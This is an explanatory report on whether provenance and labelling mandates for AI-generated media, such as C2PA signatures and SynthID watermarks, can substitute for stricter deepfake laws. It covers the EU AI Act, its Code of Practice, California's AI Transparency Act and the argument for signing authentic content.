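# Provenance and labelling mandates for AI-generated media: a substitute for other measures against deepfakes, or a complement?

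## What is a provenance mandate, and what could it replace?

A provenance mandate is a legal duty to attach, preserve or display information about where an image, recording or video came from. Legislators have imposed such duties mainly because of synthetic media, which is content that AI has made or substantially altered. They are particularly concerned about deepfakes, which are synthetic media that realistically show a real person, place or event in a way that did not happen. Two large mandates, in the European Union's AI Act and California's AI Transparency Act, took effect on 2 August 2026. A provenance mandate leaves recipients to decide what to do with the information and does not ban any content.

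Writers on the subject disagree about whether that is enough. Katz (2026), in *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label. Cameras Are Next*, describes provenance records as an evidentiary layer on which other protections can build. Katz leads policy at Encypher, a company that develops provenance infrastructure, and discloses this. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, write that marking AI output attracts regulators because it appears to reduce the risks without the drawbacks of more interventionist measures. They also report critics' objections that the marks are easy to lose, hard to interpret and politically weak. Katz thus sees a mandate as helping other laws work, whereas regulators drawn to marking may see it as a reason not to pass them. Critics would expect a mandate used that way to achieve little.

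### One photograph and one AI image

Provenance is a record of where a piece of content came from and what people or programs did to it afterwards. The leading standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body whose steering committee includes Google and OpenAI. The standard's public name is Content Credentials. It produces signed provenance, which is provenance data with a cryptographic seal that lets anyone detect later changes to the data. Neither the European nor the Californian law names C2PA, but Katz expects many companies to comply by using its standard.

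Suppose someone photographs a flooded street with a Pixel 10, a Google phone whose camera app signs every JPEG photograph it takes. The app first computes a hash of the image, a short string of digits that a fixed procedure derives from the file. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different string. The app then writes a set of statements about the picture, called assertions. In the worked example in C2PA's (2026) technical specification, these include details of the camera, a thumbnail and the hash itself. A field named digitalSourceType records whether a camera captured the content, an AI system generated it, or both contributed. The app lists the assertions in a claim and signs the claim with a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature came from that private key, and nobody can feasibly produce the signature without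 the private key. The assertions, claim and signature together form the manifest, which the app embeds in the image file.

A signature can be trusted only if the signing key is kept secure. Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, explain how Google handles this. The phone generates its keys inside a security chip built to resist extraction. Before Google's certification authority issues a certificate for a key, it checks that the request comes from the genuine camera app on a genuine phone running genuine software. It does not learn who owns the phone. Each key signs only one picture, because reusing a key would let a stranger link a photograph someone posted anonymously to one they posted under their own name. The phone also timestamps each picture using a protected clock, even offline, so that the signature can still be verified after the certificate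 expires.

If the photographer now crops the picture in Google Photos, Google adds the crop to the record and signs again. Under C2PA's rules, each such edit produces a new manifest containing a hash of the old one, so nobody can alter an earlier manifest undetected. If the photographer instead uses software that ignores the standard, the old hash no longer matches the new pixels and the check fails. The owner can still bring the cropped file back into a compliant program, whose signature then implicitly covers any changes made in between.

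When a viewer opens the file in software that can read Content Credentials, the software recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. It checks the signature against the signer's certificate, confirms that the certificate was in force at the stamped time and has not been revoked, and traces the certificate back to an authority on a list it accepts. C2PA distinguishes three grades of manifest. A well-formed manifest follows the rules of the format. A valid manifest also has a sound signature from a certificate in force and has not been altered since signing. A trusted manifest is a valid one whose signer appears, directly or through an authority, on an accepted list. The list is needed because a forger can issue a certificate to himself. A signature made with that certificate will pass the mathematical check, but the software will not report the signer as trusted.

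Now suppose someone else asks ChatGPT for a picture of the same street under water. OpenAI attaches a manifest much as the phone did, with OpenAI as the signer and an assertion that AI generated the image. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), the company has also marked its images since May 2026 with SynthID, a watermark that Google DeepMind developed. A watermark is a signal in the content itself, usually imperceptible, that software can detect. Because the watermark alters the pixels, OpenAI has to add it before computing the hash.

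*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's watermarking system, which has marked more than ten billion images and video frames. One neural network, the encoder, makes slight changes to the finished image. Another, the decoder, looks for the resulting pattern without access to the original image or the prompt. The designers have to balance how invisible the mark is, how much alteration it survives, and how many bits of information it carries. The decoder's result is statistical, unlike that of a signature check. In their benchmarks, Gowal and colleagues set each detector to wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked images. That rate is tolerable for one person checking one picture, but they expect decoders to run over most of what people share on the web, where a million unmarked images would produce a thousand false alarms.

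The second mark is useful when somebody takes a screenshot of the fake flood and posts it. The screenshot is a new file with no manifest, but the watermark is in the pixels and may well survive. Anyone can upload the file to OpenAI's verification page, which checks for both marks. A positive result means that the content came from OpenAI's tools. Finding neither mark shows very little because, as OpenAI explains, the image may predate the marks, come from a product that does not add them, or have lost them to cropping or compression. The page does not check for other companies' marks.

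The two marks can also work together. If the watermark carries an identifier, software can use it to look up the lost manifest in an online store, an arrangement that C2PA calls a soft binding. A fingerprint can serve the same purpose. It is a looser kind of hash that stays nearly the same when the picture changes slightly, so a program can match a copy against a database. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) rate the combination of signed manifest and watermark as the most promising way to get results that can be shown to the public with high confidence. They do not give fingerprints that rating and would keep them for manual investigation.

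### What a valid signature attests

A valid signature from a trusted signer establishes who signed the manifest, and that nobody has since altered it or the content bound to it. Everything else in the manifest rests on the signer's word. According to C2PA's explainer, provenance information alone cannot establish that content is accurate or factual, and the viewer has to decide how far to believe the signer. The signer also may not be the photographer. An instance of Google's camera app signed the flood photograph, and the signature by design reveals nothing about the person who held the phone.

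An episode at Nikon shows how far a good signature and a true statement can come apart. In September 2025, as Heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* relates, a photographer named Adam Horshack found that the multiple-exposure function of the Nikon Z6 III offered a way round its authenticity check. The camera would put Nikon's signature on images that did not deserve it. Nikon suspended the service and, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*, announced that it would revoke every certificate it had issued. The same result is available without any flaw in the camera. Point a signing camera at a deepfake on a screen, Katz observes, and it will honestly certify that it captured the image. (Sony's answer is to record depth information, which can give away a flat screen.)

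A deceiver can also mislead people without altering the picture. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), an overview from the US standards agency, gives the example of a legitimate item taken out of context. A signed photograph of a flood in one year would still pass every provenance check if someone posted it as news of a flood in another. An attentive viewer may notice the mismatch if the signed time is visible, but checking the signature won't reveal that the caption is false.

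A signature does not establish that content is true or harmless. The maker of a nudification tool, software that turns an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude, could attach a valid manifest to every output, correctly declaring that AI produced it. The woman in the picture would be no better off, because her complaint is not, or not only, that viewers might mistake the image for a real photograph.

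### Signatures, watermarks and labels

"Marking" can refer to any machine-readable sign of origin, including both signed metadata and AI watermarks. Susser and colleagues call these two functionally opposite, because a digital signature should break when somebody alters the document, whereas an AI watermark should remain detectable after considerable alteration. An attacker would therefore try to forge the signature used to authenticate a real photograph, but to remove the watermark that identifies a synthetic one. A metadata manifest can also hold a full history of the file, while a watermark holds a few bits.

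A visible label, unlike both of these, is a notice to viewers that content is AI-generated or altered. Its only advantage is that people can see or hear it without special software. ChatGPT, for example, puts a visible mark on an image if the user asks for one. Young and colleagues think such labels are useful for setting norms of disclosure among honest users but weak against anyone else, because a novice can crop one out or paste one onto a genuine photograph. A machine-readable mark does nothing for an ordinary viewer until a program detects it and displays the result. A law may require the machine-readable mark, the visible label or both, and evidence about one is not evidence about the other.

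The law can also require provenance data for either AI output or real recordings. NIST notes that provenance tracking applies equally to synthetic and non-synthetic material, and the flood photograph and its fake went through much the same procedure, but the two uses support different inferences. A mark required on AI output shows that an item is AI-generated, but a missing mark shows almost nothing, because people who mean to deceive will strip it or use a model that never added one. A camera's signature is evidence that a recording is real, and a missing signature begins to count against a picture only once most cameras used by honest people add one. C2PA answers "Maybe" when asked whether people should distrust media that lack its credentials.

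Google has taken a side in this debate. Lynch and Hanna want to stop sorting content into "AI" and "not AI" and instead sort media by whether they come with verifiable proof of how they were made. Legislators have so far mostly started with AI output instead. California will also place a duty on makers of recording devices, but only from 2028.

Susser and colleagues propose a third use for watermarks. They concede much of the case against using them to judge single items, but suggest reading them in bulk, as epidemiologists test wastewater, to estimate how much of a music service or a preprint archive is synthetic. A watermark that often fails on individual songs might still work for that. But such estimates would not help the person shown in a particular deepfake, so this use bears only indirectly on whether a mandate could replace other protections.

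### The other measures

The Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a US think tank, lists legal restrictions on deepfakes, detection, and hashing and filtering beside watermarks and provenance, and holds that no single approach will suffice. The main alternatives to a provenance mandate are these:

- Bans on tools make it unlawful to supply software for a harmful purpose, nudification being the usual example.
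- Criminal offences punish the person who makes a harmful deepfake, or the person who shares it.
- Takedown duties oblige a platform to remove such content, typically after a complaint.
- Likeness rights let people sue over the unauthorised use of their face or voice.
- Liability rules make the developer of a model, or the service that hosts the model or its output, pay for harm that it could have prevented.
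- Detection software looks for traces of AI generation in content that may carry no mark at all.

All but the last are, or can be, stricter than a mandate, because they forbid, remove or penalise something, whereas a mandate only requires disclosure. Detection might instead replace a mandate by making marks unnecessary. Gowal and colleagues doubt that it would. They argue that detectors are generally less reliable than marks, and that even a perfect detector would not show which system an image came from. They work for a company that makes watermarks, but their second point holds regardless.

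The measures also act at different moments. A ban on tools applies before a picture is made, and a takedown duty applies once it is online. A provenance mandate first takes effect at creation, when a program attaches the mark, and last when a viewer or platform reads it. Between those moments, the measures can support or duplicate one another.

### Substitutes and complements

Economists state this precisely. Let M be the mandate, R some stricter rule (say, a takedown duty), and B the benefit of a set of measures, counted as the harm they prevent compared with having no measures. Economists compare B(M and R), the benefit of having both, with B(M) + B(R), the sum of what each would achieve alone.

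- If B(M and R) > B(M) + B(R), the measures are complements.
- If B(M and R) < B(M) + B(R), they are substitutes.
- If the two sides are equal, the measures are independent.

Some invented numbers will help. Suppose that deepfakes would do 100 units of harm a year if nobody did anything, that the mandate alone would prevent 5 units and that the takedown duty alone would prevent 20. If both together prevent 35, they are complements. This could happen because the marks lead platforms to deepfakes that they would otherwise have missed. If both together prevent 22, they are substitutes, perhaps because platforms would have removed most of the deceptive items anyway, before a mark could put anyone on guard. At exactly 25 each measure does its own work and neither notices the other. (Mere chance gives a slightly lower figure. If the mandate stopped a random 5% of the harm and the duty a random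 20%, one unit would fall to both, and the total would be 24. A little overlap is what one should expect before looking for any special connection.)

A mandate can be a substitute for a stricter rule without being able to *replace* it. In the case with a total of 22, the mandate and the takedown duty are substitutes, but the duty still adds 17 units to what the mandate achieves alone, while the mandate adds only 2 to what the duty achieves alone. Dropping the duty and keeping the mandate would therefore lose most of the benefit. To show that a mandate can replace a stricter rule, one has to show not only that they overlap, but also that the rule would add little once the mandate is in place, or that what it would add is worth less than the burden it imposes, in money or in restrictions on legitimate speech. The formula leaves out such burdens, which can determine whether a measure is worth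 adding. If the mandate's burden were equivalent to 4 units, the mandate would be worth adding to the duty if the two were complements (where it contributes 15) or independent (where it contributes 5), but not if they were substitutes (where it contributes 2).

B(M) may not be positive, either. NIST warns that transparency measures can create a false sense of trust. If viewers conclude that anything without an AI mark must be real, a mandate could increase the harm from unmarked deepfakes. B also varies with the kind of deepfake. A faked speech by a candidate does harm largely because people believe it, which a mark might prevent, while a fake nude does much of its harm even if nobody believes it. The same two measures may therefore be complements against one and independent against the other.

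### Harm, politics and law

The question so far has been how much harm the two measures prevent when both exist. People who ask whether labelling is a substitute for regulation often want to know how passing one affects the chances of passing the other. A legislature that has adopted a mild rule may feel that it has dealt with the problem, and companies may support the mild rule in the hope that legislators will feel this way. This is political displacement, and it can happen however much harm the two measures would prevent together.

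The two can conflict. Suppose, using the invented numbers, that the takedown duty has a 60% chance of passing without a mandate, so the expected benefit is 0.6 × 20, or 12 units. If the mandate passes first and leaves the duty with a chance p, the expected benefit for complements is 5 + 30p, because the mandate's 5 units are certain and the duty would add 30. This is less than 12 when p is below about 23%. For substitutes, the expected benefit is 5 + 17p, and the threshold is about 41%. So even a mandate that would make a takedown duty work much better can leave people worse off if it lowers the duty's chance of passing enough. But a mandate might instead raise that chance, for instance by showing legislators how much synthetic material is in circulation.

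The remaining sense of the question is legal. A statute may bar other authorities from making their own rules on the same matter, which lawyers call pre-emption. A federal law can do this to American states, and an EU law can do it to member states. A federal labelling law could therefore take away a state legislature's power to ban some class of deepfakes, even if the legislature had the votes for a ban and good evidence that the two measures would work better together.

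## What do the laws now require?

The two mandates that took effect on 2 August 2026, in the European Union and California, both require the company whose AI system makes the content to attach a hidden mark and provide a way to check for it. The EU's AI Act also requires organisations that use AI to make and publish a deepfake to label it visibly, but it does not stop platforms from discarding hidden marks. California no longer requires AI companies to offer a visible label. From January 2027 it will instead require large platforms to preserve hidden marks and show users what they contain.

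### The duties in the EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act imposes separate duties on providers and deployers. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it in the EU under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. Under Article 50(2), providers must ensure that the images, audio, video and text their systems generate or manipulate carry a machine-readable mark and are detectable as artificial. A deployer is an organisation or professional that uses an AI system. Under Article 50(4), deployers must disclose that a deepfake is artificial, clearly and no later than the moment someone first sees or hears it. They must do the same for AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

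If someone uses ChatGPT to make a picture of a real street under water, OpenAI has to mark the file. A newspaper that makes and prints such a picture also has to label it, but a person who makes one at home and posts it on social media does not. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, give almost exactly this example. The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, and the Commission counts deepfakes that individuals spread on social media in a personal capacity as such a use. An advertising agency that makes a deepfake of a celebrity must therefore label it, while a teenager who makes one of a classmate need not, although other laws may forbid what the teenager did.

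Platforms have no duties under Article 50 of the EU AI Act when they only distribute content made by others. The European Commission strongly encourages them to preserve marks and labels, but a platform that removes both does not breach Article 50.

The Act also does not require anyone to display the hidden mark to people who have not looked for it. Article 50(5) requires that people receive the information at the latest at their "first interaction or exposure", but under the guidelines, first exposure to a hidden mark occurs when a person decides to verify the content and opens a detection tool.

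Providers need not mark output when a system does not substantially alter the user's input or only assists with standard editing. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) gives spelling and grammar correction as an example. The guidelines also exclude source code, single words and captions, and messages that only machines read from the marking duty. Deployers of evidently artistic, satirical or fictional deepfakes must still disclose them, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work, such as in the credits.

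The AI Act exempts much free and open-source software from its rules, but not from Article 50, so anyone who offers an open-source image generator must mark its output. This duty applies to AI systems, not to the models inside them. A developer who publishes only a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, does not have to build in a mark. Anyone who turns those weights into an app and offers it to the public must mark the app's output. But a person who runs the weights on a home computer for private purposes may be able to produce a deepfake that nobody had to mark or label.

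Violations can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026). Since 2 August, the duty to label has applied to all deployers, but the duty to mark has applied only to new systems. Lewis Silkin, a law firm, explains that providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, and that an outright ban on nudification tools began to apply the same day. Most of the generators in use in the autumn of 2026 were therefore not yet subject to the European marking duty, so figures on how many AI images carried marks at that time cannot show whether it works.

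Complying with Article 50 does not make a system or its output lawful. According to the European Commission, the article neither replaces nor limits duties under the rest of the Act, which may still prohibit a system whose output is perfectly marked. In this sense, the EU has not adopted marking as a substitute for stricter rules. National law can nevertheless exempt labelled content from an offence. DLA Piper cites Article 226-8 of the French penal code, which punishes people who spread AI-made pictures or speech of a recognisable person without permission, unless the content is obviously artificial or labelled as artificial. France has a separate offence for sexual deepfakes.

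### What the Code of Practice requires and what it encourages

Article 50(2) requires technical solutions to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", but does not explain how companies should achieve this. The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 June 2026, provides the detail. It uses "will" for measures that signatories must take, and "encouraged" or "may" for optional ones.

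Reed Smith reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the Code adequate on 8 and 9 July. Companies that sign it can therefore rely on it to demonstrate compliance, although following it is not conclusive proof. A company that prefers its own methods has to justify them to the national authorities that enforce the Act, and European Commission guidance says each authority will assess them individually.

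Signatories must mark most images, audio and video with both an imperceptible watermark and signed metadata recording that AI generated or manipulated the content. Bontcheva and colleagues require both because no single technique yet meets all four of the Act's criteria. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, concludes that only C2PA fits the Code's description of the metadata. Plain text on a web page or in a chat window cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and not even that if it is shorter than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words).

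Signatories must also offer a free detector for every mark they use, and must open it to the general public if the public may see the content. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who submit very large numbers of files, but may not charge regulators, journalists, fact-checkers or researchers. At present, someone with a suspicious picture may have to try one company's detector after another. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make watermark detection work across companies. They can adopt a common method for sending queries, add readable information to the content indicating which detector to use, build a shared detector, or use a comparable solution.

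The Code's durability requirements are extensive but set no maximum error rate. Companies must test whether their marks survive compression, screenshots, cropping, and printing and rescanning, and whether they resist deliberate removal and forgery. Until regulators recognise common benchmarks, companies will test against internal ones, so it will be hard to compare their results or to show that a company has failed. Signatories must also keep existing metadata when a user feeds a marked file into their systems, forbid users to strip it, and refrain from selling tools for removing marks. Bontcheva and colleagues acknowledge that signatories cannot guarantee that those further down the chain will comply.

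The Code's rules for deployers cover the visible label, which must include the letters "AI" and be noticeable without a click, for example in the top right corner of a picture. Audio deepfakes need a spoken notice at the start, and videos should repeat the label at intervals where possible, so that people who join late or see only a clip do not miss it. In user tests across several member states, icons that included a word such as "modified" were clearer than icons without one. The Code encourages deployers to add such a word but does not require it.

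The Code has drawn the strongest criticism for also making some information in the hidden mark optional. Signatories must record in the metadata whether AI generated or manipulated the content, but the Code only encourages them to add the name of the system and its provider, the time, and the kind of editing. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that took part in the drafting, regards this as the Code's main failing. It wants the Code to require a record of where content came from and what happened to it, with protections for privacy.

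The bare statement is much more helpful for a wholly synthetic picture than for a genuine photograph edited with AI. If a picture of a flood is wholly synthetic, the statement answers the viewer's main question, and the signature will usually show which company signed it. With edited photographs, one person might remove a lamp post from a picture of a real flood, while another adds water to a picture of a dry street. Both files could carry the same statement that AI manipulated them, and only the fuller record would distinguish them.

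WITNESS also objects that the Code encourages but does not require marking by open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, even though some of the most harmful content comes from them. For open-source releases, the Code reduces its ban on stripping metadata to a note in the documentation that alerts users to good practice. This leniency is understandable because a developer has little control over software that other people run and rewrite, but it leaves the mandate weakest where users are most free to remove safeguards. WITNESS also criticises the Code for lacking strong requirements for public reporting and independent oversight, and for making it optional to teach people what the labels mean.

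WITNESS does not think that fixing these gaps would make labelling sufficient. It describes the Code as one part of a wider framework and not a substitute for laws on removal and redress, particularly for intimate images that people make and share privately. According to the European Commission's question-and-answer page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, its AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, so the optional measures could become mandatory later.

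The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories to the Code as of 18 November 2026. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 had signed both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs. Adobe, Amazon, Midjourney and xAI are not on the list. Article 50 still applies to them, and they may mark their output without having signed. Their absence also does not necessarily reflect a general attitude to European regulation. Euronews (2025) reported that in 2025 Amazon signed an earlier EU code on general-purpose AI that Meta refused to sign.

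### California's three statutes

California's AI Transparency Act began with SB 942, passed in 2024, which placed duties on large AI companies. In 2025, AB 853 extended the act to platforms, model hosts and makers of recording devices. SB 1000, enacted on 30 September 2026 with immediate effect, rewrote the AI companies' duties less than two months after they began. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), an analysis of a June draft, describes the act's overall plan as labelling all AI output as fake, labelling much real content as real, and displaying those labels prominently online.

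The final text of SB 1000, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, applies to anyone who produces a generative AI system publicly accessible in California. Until September the law covered only systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. To the extent technically feasible, providers must embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, but not in text. The disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, and must follow or work with widely recognised industry standards. Minor changes such as cropping, resizing or adjusting the colour do not trigger the duty.

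California's disclosure must contain much of what the European Code only encourages. It must give the provider's name, the name and version of the system, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content, or link to a permanent website with these details. A company that uses one marking method worldwide will therefore have to include them anyway. This only partly addresses WITNESS's complaint, because California's list does not include a history of edits.

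Providers must also offer a free verification tool, as in Europe, but they may direct users to a suitable tool made by someone else. The tool may not reveal personal information found in a file unless the person concerned has expressly agreed. *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from Senator Josh Becker's office, quotes a statement by the chairs of the European working group on marking that describes the two sets of rules as aligned. That description fits the hidden marks, but not visible labels or platforms' duties. (The date in the statute is 2 August.)

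SB 942 had required providers to offer users the option of a visible label, but SB 1000 removed that requirement. Becker, who wrote the bill, argued in the committee's analysis that visible labels imply that unlabelled content is authentic and labelled content is suspect, whether or not either is true. Removing the requirement probably makes little difference to deliberate deception, because users chose whether to add the label and a deceiver would have declined. However, ordinary viewers in California will depend on platforms to show them the hidden information.

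That duty begins on 1 January 2027. According to the text of the 2025 statute in AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025), it covers social media, file-sharing services, search engines, and messaging services that let a user reach more than 100 people at once, provided that they had more than two million unique monthly users over the preceding year. These platforms must do the following:

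- detect provenance data that follows widely adopted standards;
- tell users clearly when reliable data of this kind show that AI generated or substantially altered an item, or that a device recorded it;
- let users inspect the data on the platform, in a downloaded copy or through a link; and
- refrain from knowingly stripping the data or any digital signature, to the extent technically feasible.

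The standards requirement explains one of the less conspicuous changes in SB 1000, which is that a provider's mark must now also be compatible with recognised standards. Platforms do not have to look for a company's private watermark, so under the earlier law an AI company could have complied with a mark that no platform was obliged to read. Becker gave this gap as a reason for the new bill. Platforms' duty to look for marks should now cover the marks that providers must add, but platforms still do not have to find or label synthetic media that arrive without a mark.

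Also from January 2027, websites that offer AI systems' source code or model weights for download may not knowingly make available a system that fails to place the required disclosures. Unlike Article 50, this rule covers open models at the point of distribution. However, it applies only to websites that act knowingly, and users can still alter the software after downloading it. For licensed systems, SB 1000 addresses alteration through a series of notices. A provider who knows that an identifiable licensee has broken the marking function has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. Once notified, the licensee has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using it and to report back. If it does not, the provider must inform the state's Attorney General. But as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) notes, providers have no duty to monitor licensees,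 so those who do not may never learn of a violation that would require them to act.

From 2028, the law will also cover genuine recordings. Cameras, phones and voice recorders first produced for sale in California on or after 1 January of that year must embed a hidden disclosure by default and let users choose whether to include it. The disclosure will state the manufacturer's name, the device's model and version, and when the recording was made. Manufacturers must comply only as far as is technically feasible and consistent with established standards. Devices that people already own will be unaffected, so many genuine photographs will still lack a disclosure for years after 2028.

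SB 1000 ended the exemptions for television, streaming and films, leaving one for video games without user-generated content. AI systems designed primarily as assistive technology for people with disabilities are exempt until 2029, and a provider who falsely claims this status faces a penalty of $50,000 per violation. The ordinary penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day on which an AI provider, platform or device maker breaks the law counts as a separate violation. The Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsels can sue to collect these penalties. If a court counted one violation a day, a full year would cost about $1.8 million, which is trivial for the largest companies and far below the European maximum, but could be serious for the small developers that SB 1000 brought within the law.

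| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Providers of AI systems; organisations and professionals who use them | Producers of publicly accessible generative AI systems; large platforms and model hosts from 2027; makers of recording devices from 2028 |
| Hidden mark | Required on images, audio, video and text | Required on images, audio and video |
| Visible label | Required on deepfakes and some public-interest text, except from private users | No duty on AI companies; large platforms must show available provenance data from 2027 |
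| Duty to preserve marks | None for platforms under Article 50; Code signatories must keep metadata on files their AI systems process | Large platforms may not knowingly strip standard provenance data from 2027 |
| Recording devices | No duty | Hidden disclosure by default on new devices from 2028 |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately |

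### Other countries and states

China's labelling rules took effect before those of the EU and California. Since 1 September 2025 they have required both a label that users can perceive and a hidden one in the metadata on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, according to Starling Lab's *Data Integrity in the AI Era* (2026). China thus combines the hidden mark that California requires with the kind of visible label that the EU requires mainly for deepfakes.

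South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to indicate that generative AI produced an output, and to give clear notice when synthetic sound, images or video could pass for real. India amended its rules for internet intermediaries the following month. Services that create synthetic content must now label it visibly and embed metadata. The largest social media companies must ask uploaders to declare such content, and must take steps to check those declarations. India therefore puts some of the burden on the person posting, whereas the EU exempts people whose use is private.

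When Starling Lab surveyed the field in May 2026, the US Congress had bills pending but had passed no general provenance mandate. New York was considering a mandate that would require AI companies to attach provenance data and social platforms to preserve it. A narrower New York law, which took effect on 9 June 2026, requires advertisers to conspicuously disclose when they use a synthetic performer. The penalty is $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for each later one. Tennessee has begun piloting the use of provenance data on its own emergency-management content, which aims to make official messages verifiable without regulating fake content.

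## Could signing authentic content be enough by itself?

Tennessee's pilot tries to make official messages verifiable and doesn't target fakes. Some technologists would extend this approach to all media, and see it as a reason not to restrict deepfakes at all. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, made the best-known case for the idea in "Why AI Will Save the World" (2023), an essay that opposes most proposals for regulating AI. He accepts that AI will help criminals, but as Fortune (2023) reported, he thinks people can fight fake content by building systems that let users verify themselves and real content. In the essay, he proposes using cryptographic signatures to do this. ATL Protocol, which promotes a system for timestamping data, quotes a shorter version from Joe Rogan's podcast: "You flip it. You focus on the real stuff." The investor Fred Wilson reached much the same conclusion in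 AVC's *Sign Everything*.

### The argument for signing what is real

The argument for relying on signatures is that people with genuine recordings usually want to be believed, so they have a reason to sign. A duty to mark AI output depends on cooperation from whoever makes the deepfake, or at least from their software, and a deceiver won't cooperate. If nearly everyone with something genuine to show signs it, nobody has to find the fakes, because viewers can doubt whatever lacks a signature. It then matters much less how realistic deepfakes become, or whether someone made them with an open-weight model that adds no marks.

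Signing also does not restrict speech. A satirist can still publish a fake speech by a president without asking anyone. So can a liar, though fewer people will believe it. Unlike bans and takedown duties, signing does not require an official or moderator to decide which fakes are harmful, a judgement that is hard to make fairly when the deepfake shows a politician. This is a considerable advantage for anyone who fears that governments would abuse a power to remove false content, or who doubts that American courts would allow such a power.

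Byrne (2023) argues that signing also deters fakes. AI cannot forge a digital signature, he says, at least for the foreseeable future, so anyone who passes off a fake as signed content must do it under their own identity and will be shamed if caught. But he also predicts a return to "a 1960s-era propaganda environment" once people expect every statement and image to come with an identity, presumably because unknown speakers would struggle to get a hearing. Designers can reduce this problem by hiding who signed, as Google's camera app does by signing each picture with a different key. They then lose the deterrent, because the photographer's reputation is no longer at stake.

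The strategy also needs almost everyone to take part. Let f be the share of videos in circulation that are deceptive fakes, and s the share of genuine videos that carry a trusted signature. If no fake carries one, the chance that an unsigned video is fake is f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − s)). Suppose that f is 2%. If half of genuine videos are signed, an unsigned video has about a 4% chance of being fake, compared with 2% if none are signed. If 90% are signed, the chance is still only 17%, so a viewer who rejected every unsigned video would be wrong about five times out of six. At 99%, the chance reaches 67%. Until signing is close to universal, distrusting unsigned videos mostly penalises honest people whose older phones cannot sign them.

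Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, thinks people can learn to distrust unsigned images because society has made a similar change before. In an interview described in *Ex-Palantir turned politician Alex Bores says AI deepfakes are a ‘solvable problem’* (Smith, 2025), he compares C2PA with HTTPS, the technology behind secure websites. Sceptics in the 1990s doubted that consumers would ever trust financial transactions online, and digital certificates helped to change their minds. Customers would now be suspicious if their bank's website loaded without HTTPS, and Bores wants people to react the same way to an image without cryptographic proof. He recognises that creators must attach the proof, so doing so has to become the default.

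But Bores disagrees with Andreessen's conclusion. He told the same interviewers that laws against harmful uses, such as deepfake child sexual abuse material, are still vital. Some of the worst cases involve sexual images of schoolgirls, which can do harm even when clearly labelled, so signing cannot be a full substitute. The precedents are relevant to whether signing could be enough for harms that depend on deception.

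### What HTTPS achieved

When a browser opens a secure website, the site presents a certificate in which an authority vouches that the holder of a particular key controls the site's domain name. The browser checks the certificate and encrypts the connection. Netscape introduced this system in the mid-1990s, but for about twenty years most sites used it only for payments and passwords, because certificates cost money and were a nuisance to install.

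A few organisations then changed the incentives. In 2014 Google began to favour secure sites slightly in its search results. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, started giving certificates away in 2015 and automated their installation. In 2018 Google's Chrome browser began to label every page without HTTPS "Not secure". No general law required any of this. Browser makers enforced the system, since they decide which authorities their software accepts. When an intruder used the Dutch authority DigiNotar to issue false certificates in 2011, browser makers stopped accepting its certificates, and the company was bankrupt within weeks.

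Andreessen wants the free market to decide AI's future, a theme of *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023). This history supports him in one respect, since private companies made authentication nearly universal without a mandate. But they could do so because almost all web traffic passed through a few browsers. People see photographs and videos in dozens of apps, few of which would lose users by showing an unsigned picture, and many of which discard signatures on upload. Old material is another obstacle, because a camera can't retroactively sign a photograph it took in 2015, whereas a website owner who sees the warning can install a certificate the same afternoon.

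C2PA has a list of approved certificate authorities, like the ones browser makers keep. Katz points out that the firms that build the signing tools, such as Adobe, also set the rules and decide which signers to trust, and suggests that libraries, archives and museums could share the job. But decisions about which signers to trust will have little effect unless the apps in which people view media act on them. From 2027, California will require large platforms to show provenance data, so regulation will supply some of the missing enforcement.

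Even with universal HTTPS, a certificate proves only that the browser has reached the domain in the address bar, not that the site is honest. A fraudster who registers an address resembling a bank's can get a valid certificate for it. When Google removed the padlock symbol from Chrome in 2023, it explained that nearly all phishing sites (fake sites that steal passwords) used HTTPS and therefore displayed the padlock. Certificate authorities had earlier sold a more expensive certificate that showed the owner's legal name. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll obtained a genuine one for Stripe, Inc, the name of a well-known payments firm, by registering a company under that name in Kentucky.

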